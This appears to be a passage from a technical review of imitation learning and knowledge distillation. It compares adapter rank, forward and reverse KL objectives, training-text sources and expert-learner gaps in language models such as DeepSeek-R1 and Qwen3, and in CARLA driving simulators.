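where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the *rank*. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, and an adapter of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The policy class is then the set of models that differ from the starting model by a change of rank $r$ or less in each adapted matrix.

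An expert made by ordinary fine-tuning usually lies outside this class. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of typical adapters. Their models trained with adapters did worse at programming and maths than fully fine-tuned ones, but lost less of their earlier abilities.

Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reached a more favourable conclusion in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Adapters matched full fine-tuning on small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided that they were on all layers of the network and had a tuned learning rate. They fell behind when the dataset held more information than they could store. In reinforcement learning, they kept up even at very low rank. The researchers explain that a single reward per answer carries very little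 information, whereas a written answer carries some in every token. An adapter large enough for reinforcement learning may therefore be too small for imitation.

For the table of Qwen3 models, Li and colleagues trained all the weights of the 0.6B and 1.7B learners but used adapters for the 4B and 8B learners, which were too large to fully fine-tune on their hardware. The learners whose gains disappeared were therefore also the ones with a restricted policy class. All four had the same learning rate, 0.00001, although Schulman and colleagues found that the best rate for adapters is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The two larger learners may have changed too little in 800 steps, in which case the missing gains would be due to optimisation error rather than model size or adapter rank.

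Adapters could also make the own-family comparison more informative. An experimenter could train the original model to imitate its improved copy using adapters of rank 1, 4, 16 and 64, and then by updating all its weights. The expert, the tasks and the starting point would stay the same while the policy class grew until it contained the expert. Running fine-tuning and on-policy distillation at each rank would show whether the advantage of interaction appears as the class shrinks.

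### Forward KL, reverse KL and entropy

Designers of language models usually combine forward KL with text written by the expert, and reverse KL with text written by the learner. These pairings follow from comparing whole responses. Most training instead compares the two models' probabilities one token at a time and ignores how each token affects later text, so designers can choose the direction of KL and the source of the text separately.

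Zucchet and Linderman derive what forward KL does to a learner that cannot match its expert. A language model computes a score $z$ for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, so that $\log\pi=z-\log Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiply all the scores by $1+\varepsilon$. At the best weights, this small change cannot alter the average loss to first order, which requires

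$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[z]$$

on average over the training text. Since $Z$ is the same for every token, the average of $-\log\pi$ must then be the same whether the learner or the expert supplies the tokens. In the first case this average is the learner's entropy, and in the second it is the log-loss. Therefore, again on average,

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi)=\mathcal{H}(\pi_E)+KL(\pi_E\|\pi).$$

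The learner's entropy is higher than the expert's by exactly the remaining forward KL divergence. The same is true of the learner that steered into the obstacle because its policy was limited to a single bell curve. Its forward KL from the expert was 1.61, and its entropy was higher by the same amount.

The rule should hold for any model that has finished training on text, even though the expert in this case is an unknown distribution of human writing. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on the OLMo 2 models, with 1B to 32B parameters, and the Pythia models, with 70 million to 12B. In both families, the models' entropy was very close to their log-loss on the data they had last trained on. After fine-tuning on new data, the rule no longer held for the OLMo 2 models on the original text. The rule can't be used to calculate how much of the loss is misspecification error, because nobody knows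 the entropy of human writing.

Reverse KL has no such identity. In a small simulated model, it usually made the learner less random than the expert, but it made the learner more random when the task was too hard for the learner or the expert's choices varied widely. When learner and expert are already close, forward and reverse KL give nearly the same updates. This may be one reason fine-tuning and on-policy distillation did equally well with an expert from the learner's own family.

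To see whether the direction of the KL divergence or the source of the training text matters more, Zucchet and Linderman trained a Qwen3-0.6B model on maths problems. They tested forward and reverse KL on text written by the learner and by the expert, with three different experts, and ran each of the twelve combinations with one seed. Forward KL raised the learner's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every case. Text written by the learner led to slightly higher entropy than text written by the expert, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of KL direction. On-policy distillation is known for making models less varied, and these runs suggest that the usual choice of reverse KL is the main reason.

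The effect on accuracy depended on how the researchers sampled the answers. During training they sampled at temperature 1, and reverse KL scored slightly above the untrained learner while forward KL scored below it. In the final test they sampled at temperature 0.6, and all twelve runs scored between 43.00% and 46.27% on MATH500, above the untrained learner's 42.87%. Zucchet and Linderman caution that forward KL's lower accuracy at temperature 1 may largely come from its higher entropy rather than from what the learner has learned. The final test also allowed answers four times as long and removed the least likely tokens, so temperature may not explain all of the change.

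Sampling temperature can have a large effect on success rates. Suppose a solution has 200 steps, each with one right and one wrong token, and any wrong token makes the answer wrong. At temperature 1, a learner with a 0.2% chance of error at each step succeeds 67% of the time, and a learner with a 0.5% chance succeeds 37% of the time. At temperature 0.6, the same learners succeed 99% and 97% of the time. A ranking of training methods at only one temperature could therefore depend more on the sampling than on the methods.

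### Whose text the learner trains on

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran a similar comparison with higher learning rates. The experts were 8B Llama models, each trained for one task, and the learner was a 1B model. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown. They ran each setting with three seeds.

Averaged over the three tasks, the best accuracy was 72% with the learner's own text and 73% with the expert's. Forward KL reached 71% to 73% with either source and at both learning rates. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

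The updates themselves show why reverse KL is less reliable. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to the score of a token $v$ are

$$\text{forward: }\ \pi(v)-\pi_E(v),\qquad \text{reverse: }\ \pi(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_E(v)}-KL(\pi\|\pi_E)\right].$$

If the expert chooses one of two possible tokens 90% of the time and the learner chooses it 0.1% of the time, the derivative for that token is −0.90 under forward KL and −0.009 under reverse KL. Reverse KL pushes the learner towards the token about a hundred times more weakly because the learner hardly ever chooses it. When the two models differ, text written by the expert contains many such tokens. But reverse KL can produce a very large update when the learner often chooses a token that the expert almost never chooses.

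To test this explanation, Piskorz and colleagues generated the Countdown training text by blending the two models' probabilities in different proportions. With forward KL, accuracy stayed above 80% for every blend. With reverse KL at the lower learning rate, accuracy was good when the text was close to the learner's own and fell as the text became more like the expert's. On the medical questions, training on the expert's text with reverse KL at the lower learning rate gave an accuracy of only 5.7%.

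These results and those of Zucchet and Linderman both indicate that forward KL can leave a learner with the right answers among its most likely choices but too much probability on everything else. The results seem to conflict because forward KL looked worse during training in Zucchet and Linderman's study, but Piskorz and colleagues measured accuracy at a temperature of 0.5 in their main comparison. When they tested a learner partway through on-policy training with forward KL, it did well at temperatures up to 0.7, and its accuracy dropped sharply at 1.0.

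The same training run shows that divergence can be low even when the learner is far from imitating the expert. Early in training, the learner wrote long stretches of incoherent text. On this text, both models spread their predictions over nearly the whole vocabulary, so the forward KL between them was small. A low divergence on the learner's own text is good evidence of imitation only if the expert would ever write something like that text.

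Other measures favoured different choices. Allowing ten attempts at each Countdown problem helped learners trained with forward KL more than those trained with reverse KL, which fits forward KL's higher entropy. With either direction of KL, learners trained on their own text solved 10 to 15 percentage points more of the harder, four-number Countdown problems than those trained on the expert's text. But after 300 further steps of reinforcement learning on these problems, some learners that had trained on the expert's text reached the highest scores, despite starting near zero.

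Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, regardless of who wrote the training text. The learning rate cannot explain why Zhang and colleagues saw a larger loss on MMLU with an outside expert, since they used the same fine-tuning settings for both kinds of expert. Forgetting appears to depend both on the size of the updates and on how much the training text differs from the model's usual writing.

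The comparison also makes it harder to claim that interaction helps because of misspecification. A 1B learner very probably can't represent an 8B expert, yet the expert's text worked as well as the learner's own on the trained tasks. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which concerns experts that rarely write answers the learner could give. Here the experts' answers averaged only about 94 to 135 tokens, and the learner may have been able to give many of them.

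In another experiment, a 1.5B maths model served as the expert for a general model of the same size and nearly the same design, so the learner should have been able to come close to it. The expert's answers averaged 622 tokens. Scores ranged from 53.3% to 59.0% across settings, compared with 53.1% before training, and on-policy training with reverse KL did best. This is weak evidence, because each setting had one run and the researchers picked the best version by its score on the test problems. Still, on-policy training had an advantage with an expert close to the learner but not with a much larger one, although the length of the answers may have mattered more than realisability.

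### Experts shown the answer

In self-distillation, the expert is the same model as the learner, but it is also given a solution or other help. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) found that this help makes the expert's answers less varied, and that the learner's answers become less varied too.

This is compatible with the result of Hossain and colleagues that the averaged policy is at least as random as the informed expert, because the learner can end up more random than the expert but less random than it was before training. In self-distillation, the learner can also lose randomness repeatedly, because each new expert comes from the latest learner.

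An example shows how the direction of KL affects this loop. A learner can phrase a correct answer in two ways and uses the first 60% of the time. The expert sees one of the learner's answers and repeats its phrasing 90% of the time. Forward KL gives the learner the arithmetic average of the expert's probabilities, so the learner uses the first phrasing 58% of the time after one round and approaches 50% over many rounds. Reverse KL gives the geometric average, so the share rises to 61% after one round and approaches 75% over many. If the expert repeats the phrasing 99% of the time, forward KL still leads to 50%, but reverse KL leads to about 99%.

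Zucchet and Linderman studied a 7B model that learned to answer chemistry questions from an expert. The expert saw a correct answer that the learner had sampled for the same question. The learner's entropy collapsed with reverse KL, and also when the expert changed at every step along with the learner. They repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a 0.6B model and three seeds. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model trained with reverse KL scored lower than it had before training, while models trained with objectives closer to forward KL kept improving even at three times that rate.

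Their experiments support several repairs:

- An objective halfway between forward and reverse KL, which kept the entropy steady.
- An expert that follows the learner slowly. Each step moved its weights only 5% of the way towards the learner's, which was enough to prevent the collapse.
- A count of the probability that falls outside the compared tokens. To save computation, designers often compare only the learner's most likely tokens, 100 in this case. Treating all the others as one extra token kept the learner's entropy higher than leaving them out.

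As long as the entropy did not collapse, these settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. A designer who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of variety until the entropy had collapsed. Zucchet and Linderman also found that another self-distillation project described reverse KL in its paper but used forward KL in its code, so a paper's stated objective may need checking against the code.

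Hidden instructions can also fail to transfer because of the training loss and the text the learner trains on. Piskorz and colleagues gave a 3B expert a correct worked example and told it to answer only in Spanish. A 1.5B learner without the instruction then imitated it on science questions. The learner switched almost entirely to Spanish when trained with forward KL or on text written by the expert. It mostly kept writing in English when trained with reverse KL on its own text.

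Missing information cannot explain this failure, because the instruction was the same for every question and the learner could have always written in Spanish. The researchers suggest instead that the learner began its answers in English and the expert, asked to continue English text, still gave English words a reasonable probability. On this account, a good English continuation was enough to keep the reverse KL low. This is an advantage for someone who wants only the expert's knowledge of science, because the learner doesn't pick up an irrelevant habit, but it is a large difference for someone who wants the learner to behave like the expert.

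Experts that look at images can have both kinds of advantage. If the expert sees an enlarged crop of a photograph and the learner sees the whole photograph at full resolution, the crop adds no information, and the learner lacks only the skill to find the right detail. More training or a larger model could supply that skill. But if the learner's copy is too blurred to read a street sign that is clear in the crop, no amount of training can teach it to read the sign. Imitation then leads to the same averaging as in the example of the two doors. The learner picks a street name according to how often each one fits a similar blur in the training data, and never learns to say that it cannot read the sign.

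## Differences observed in released and deployed systems

Released models are the size people use and do the tasks people want done, so measuring them can reveal differences that a small experiment would miss. But nobody chose their restrictions to study the effects. A released learner usually differs from its expert in size, starting weights and training data at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to a difference in behaviour.

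### DeepSeek-R1 and its 8B learner

DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base on reasoning written by its own DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has more than 80 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared the expert with the fine-tuned learner on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Each model gave 840 responses, 14 per problem.

| Measure | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Response length, in bins of 5,000 tokens (total variation) | 30.0 |
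| Use of "wait" | 29.1 |
| Use of "thus" | 24.9 |
| Use of "maybe" | 23.3 |
| Use of "alternatively" | 6.2 |
| Correct answers | 5.5 |

The length and word figures are lower bounds on the behavioural distance. Total variation is the largest difference between the models' probabilities for any event, and "the response contains *wait*" is only one event. Sorting responses by length treats all responses in a bin as identical, which can hide differences between the models but not create them. Two samples of 840 responses from one model would differ by chance, but only by about 6 points if the lengths fell evenly into 12 bins.

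With a total variation of 0.30, someone who saw only the length of a response could correctly guess which model wrote it 65% of the time. Guesses based on the full text would be far more accurate. If the two models' next-token probabilities differed by a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 at every step, the total variation between their responses would be at least 0.99 over 10,000 tokens. A total variation that large allows almost any gap in accuracy, so the general bound does not explain why the measured gap is only 5.5 points.

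The gap is also larger on other tests. The table combines DeepSeek's published scores for the expert with its scores for the learner. A university web page, *DeepSeek R1*, repeats the learner's scores.

| Test | Expert | 8B learner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 91.4 | 86.0 | 5.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.5 | 76.3 | 11.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 79.4 | 61.5 | 17.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 73.3 | 60.5 | 12.8 |

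The two AIME gaps average 8.3 points here, compared with the 5.5 that Zhang and colleagues measured. Sampling error and different test settings could explain the difference, but HMMT is also a mathematics competition and its gap is more than twice as large.

These scores are not enough to determine what causes the gaps. DeepSeek trained a small model on a limited number of responses for a limited number of steps, and any weight decay would add regularisation bias. Training the same model on ten times as many responses would show how much of the gap comes from finite data. Training a larger model on the original responses would test the effect of size, although a larger model may also be easier to train.

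### Scores in developers' reports

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models in which the largest served as experts for the smaller ones. The smaller models were trained first on the experts' answers and then by on-policy distillation. The table shows the models' scores when they reason before answering.

| Test | 235B expert | 32B expert | 8B learner | 4B learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
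| AIME 2024 | 85.7 | 81.4 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| MATH-500 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 71.1 | 68.4 | 62.0 | 55.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.3 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 84.6 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 61.1 |

The developers list both large models as experts without saying which one trained which learner, so the 8B model's gap on AIME 2025 could be 5.6 or 14.2 points. On MATH-500 the gap nearly disappears because all four models solve almost every problem. The 4B model scores 1.7 points lower than the 8B model on AIME 2025 but 13.9 points lower in creative writing. Smaller size may therefore limit some skills more than others, though the 4B model also started from weaker pretrained weights.

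DeepSeek's 8B learner started from the same pretrained model as Qwen3-8B but scored 86.0 on AIME 2024, 10 points more than Qwen3-8B and slightly more than Qwen's 235B expert. Unless the two developers' test settings differed a great deal, some 8B policy can match Qwen's experts on that test, so model size alone doesn't explain Qwen3-8B's shortfall there. Size could still prevent a single 8B model from matching an expert on everything at once. Qwen also trained Qwen3-8B to answer without reasoning first, and Qwen3-8B scores 0.9 points higher than DeepSeek's learner on GPQA-Diamond.

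Qwen's developers also compared two ways of continuing to train an 8B model that had already learned from the experts' answers:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

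On-policy distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the computing time, not counting the time needed to train the expert. But no learner in the comparison continued training on the expert's answers alone, so the table does not show that training on the learner's own text caused the improvement. The two added stages also differ in their objective and in how much feedback each answer provides, and Piskorz and colleagues warn that such differences can confound these comparisons.

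The developers add that distillation helped the learner solve new problems. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both shares unchanged. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so each increase is one extra problem.

A learner can also be as large as its experts. For MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309B model, the technology company Xiaomi trained specialist models by reinforcement learning on separate kinds of task, then had one model imitate all of them on its own text. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on twelve tests, of which these are four:

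| Test | Learner before | Best expert | Learner after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the learner itself) | 86.2 |

Across all twelve tasks, the learner's final score ranged from 6.3 points below the best expert's to 4.1 points above it. In creative writing, the best expert was the learner's own earlier version, but the score still fell by 3.9 points. Imitating that version would have left the score unchanged, so the drop must have another cause, such as training on the other tasks or noise in the scoring.

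The learner's lead over the expert on HMMT may not come from imitation either. By default, Xiaomi's developers add a term for the quality of the answer, with weight $\alpha$, to the imitation signal. This term acts as a regulariser. If it is a simple reward $r$ for each whole answer, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_E(y)\,e^{\alpha r(y)}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the learner is right 92% of the time when the expert is right 80% of the time. Comparing runs with and without the term would show how much of the improvement comes from imitation.

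*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process, in which one model learns from separate experts in mathematics, coding and other areas through reverse KL. Combining experts restricts the learner even when each expert has the same architecture as the learner, because one set of weights has to reproduce all of them.

Some developers choose a training method because they expect a restricted policy class to be a problem. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of feedback for a 0.8B model that reads documents. One uses the expert's probability for only the token the learner wrote, and the other compares the expert's and the learner's probabilities for several of the learner's most likely tokens. The second did better overall, and the developers suggest that it helps a learner with limited capacity. It might help a large learner just as much, which they could test by repeating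 the comparison with a larger model.

### Similar answers from different reasoning

A learner can match its expert's overall pattern of behaviour but still differ from it on individual problems. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the original DeepSeek-R1 with six released learners of 1.5B to 70B parameters on problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning. They counted the tokens each model used for reasoning. The 70B learner was nearly as accurate as R1, at 96.4% against 97.2%.

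The learners' reasoning lengths had a similar overall distribution to R1's. Problem by problem, however, the correlation between a learner's reasoning length and R1's averaged only 0.32, so the learners often reasoned at length on different problems than R1 did. Pooling all the responses, as in the AIME comparison, would hide this difference.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that distillation moved the learners away from R1, because ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families had a higher correlation (0.39). The evidence for this is weaker. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the instruction-tuned models had their own training, so they don't show how the learners behaved before distillation. Hu and colleagues also counted complete answers for those models but only the reasoning part for the learners.

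*ReJump* (2025) reports movement toward the expert instead. A language model converted each solution into a tree of partial results and a sequence of calculations, checks and returns to earlier steps. On MATH-500, the similarity between R1's sequences and those of its 14B learner was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary model of the same family and size. For the trees, the similarity was 0.728 for the learner and 0.715 for the ordinary model. That difference is small enough to be due to conversion errors, since human reviewers accepted only 81% of the first conversions of R1's solutions.

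Both studies can be right because they measure different behaviour. A learner may pick up R1's habit of checking its work but do most of that checking on problems that are easy for R1.

### Expert drivers that know too much

Driving researchers have also run experiments in which they change the expert and measure the effect on the learner. Their experts often come from a simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the use of such experts to *Learning by Cheating*, a 2019 project that trained an expert on the simulator's exact state and then trained a camera-based learner to copy it.

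An expert that can see more than the learner may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The learner sees only the van, so at best it can average over what might be behind it. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this mismatch in the CARLA driving simulator. They stopped a rule-based expert from reacting to anything outside the learner's camera view or too hard to see in the dark or bad weather. They also made the expert slow down in poor visibility, brake near visible hazards and leave more room for oncoming cars, because the learner cannot judge speeds as precisely as the expert can.

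The learner used cameras and a laser scanner. Its architecture and amount of data stayed the same, so the improvement in the table's second row comes from the change of expert. The researchers then removed a small network that had made the learner rely too heavily on the next point of its route, and gave the learner three route points instead of one. Each score is an average of three trained models.

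| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Learner with the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Learner with the aligned expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Small network removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, more sensors and a larger image network | 62 | 95.2 |
| The aligned expert itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The expert performed about as well as before on both benchmarks, so the learner's improvement did not come from copying a better driver. But the expert's view became narrower and its driving more cautious at the same time, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The jump to 62 also reflects several changes. In a separate test with a smaller image network, adding the laser scanner to the cameras raised the Longest6 score from 43 to 52, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem.

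The aligned expert helped much more on Longest6, whose routes are about 2 kilometres long, than on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Suppose a driver finishes every route, commits one infraction per kilometre on average, and loses 30% of its remaining score each time. It averages 55 on the long routes and 96 on the short ones. Halving the infraction rate raises these scores to 74 and 98, so the same improvement in driving raises the score far more on long routes.

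The learner scored 4.0 and the original expert 58.5 on a harder benchmark, with routes averaging 12 kilometres in a town missing from the training data. Adding recordings from that town raised the learner's score to 14.7, which closed about a fifth of the gap.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap on the other two benchmarks to the limits of behaviour cloning, such as compounding errors, but did not test this explanation. They propose using DAgger or reinforcement learning instead. *OPTED* (2026) follows DAgger's approach and prepares the expert for the learner's mistakes. During training, the expert continues after a collision or after leaving the road, so that it learns to recover.

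The driving score can also be a poor measure of how closely a learner follows its expert. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) measures how often CARLA drivers decide correctly whether to stop or continue. The expert had a driving score of 79.8 and a decision accuracy of 0.74. BridgeDrive, a learned driver, came fairly close on driving score, with 71.8, but its decision accuracy was only 0.26. TransFuser++, the learner that Nguyen and colleagues started from, had a driving score of only 59.5 but a higher decision accuracy than BridgeDrive, at 0.49.

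### Simulators, recordings and roads

All the driving scores so far come from simulators. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a camera-based version of their learner on recordings from real roads. In these tests the model proposes a path for the next four or five seconds but does not control a car, so its mistakes have little or no effect on the images it receives next.

On NAVSIM v1, one of these benchmarks, the learner scored 86.4 and the human drivers 94.5. On a Waymo benchmark of rare and dangerous situations, the learner scored 7.76 and the human drivers 8.10. A simple network that knew only the car's own motion, and could not see the road, scored 7.31 on the Waymo benchmark. The learner's gap to the human score was therefore more than two fifths as large as that network's.

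Adding simulated data raised the learner's scores from baselines of 85.4 on NAVSIM v1 and 7.51 on the Waymo benchmark. The researchers used that data only to teach the learner to recognise its surroundings, because their expert's driving style differs from a human's. These improvements are therefore not evidence that aligning the expert helps on real roads.

None of these results comes from a learner driving a car on a road. Nguyen and colleagues also leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. They could edit the rules of a simulated expert, but human drivers will still use information that the car's cameras miss, for example by glancing over a shoulder.
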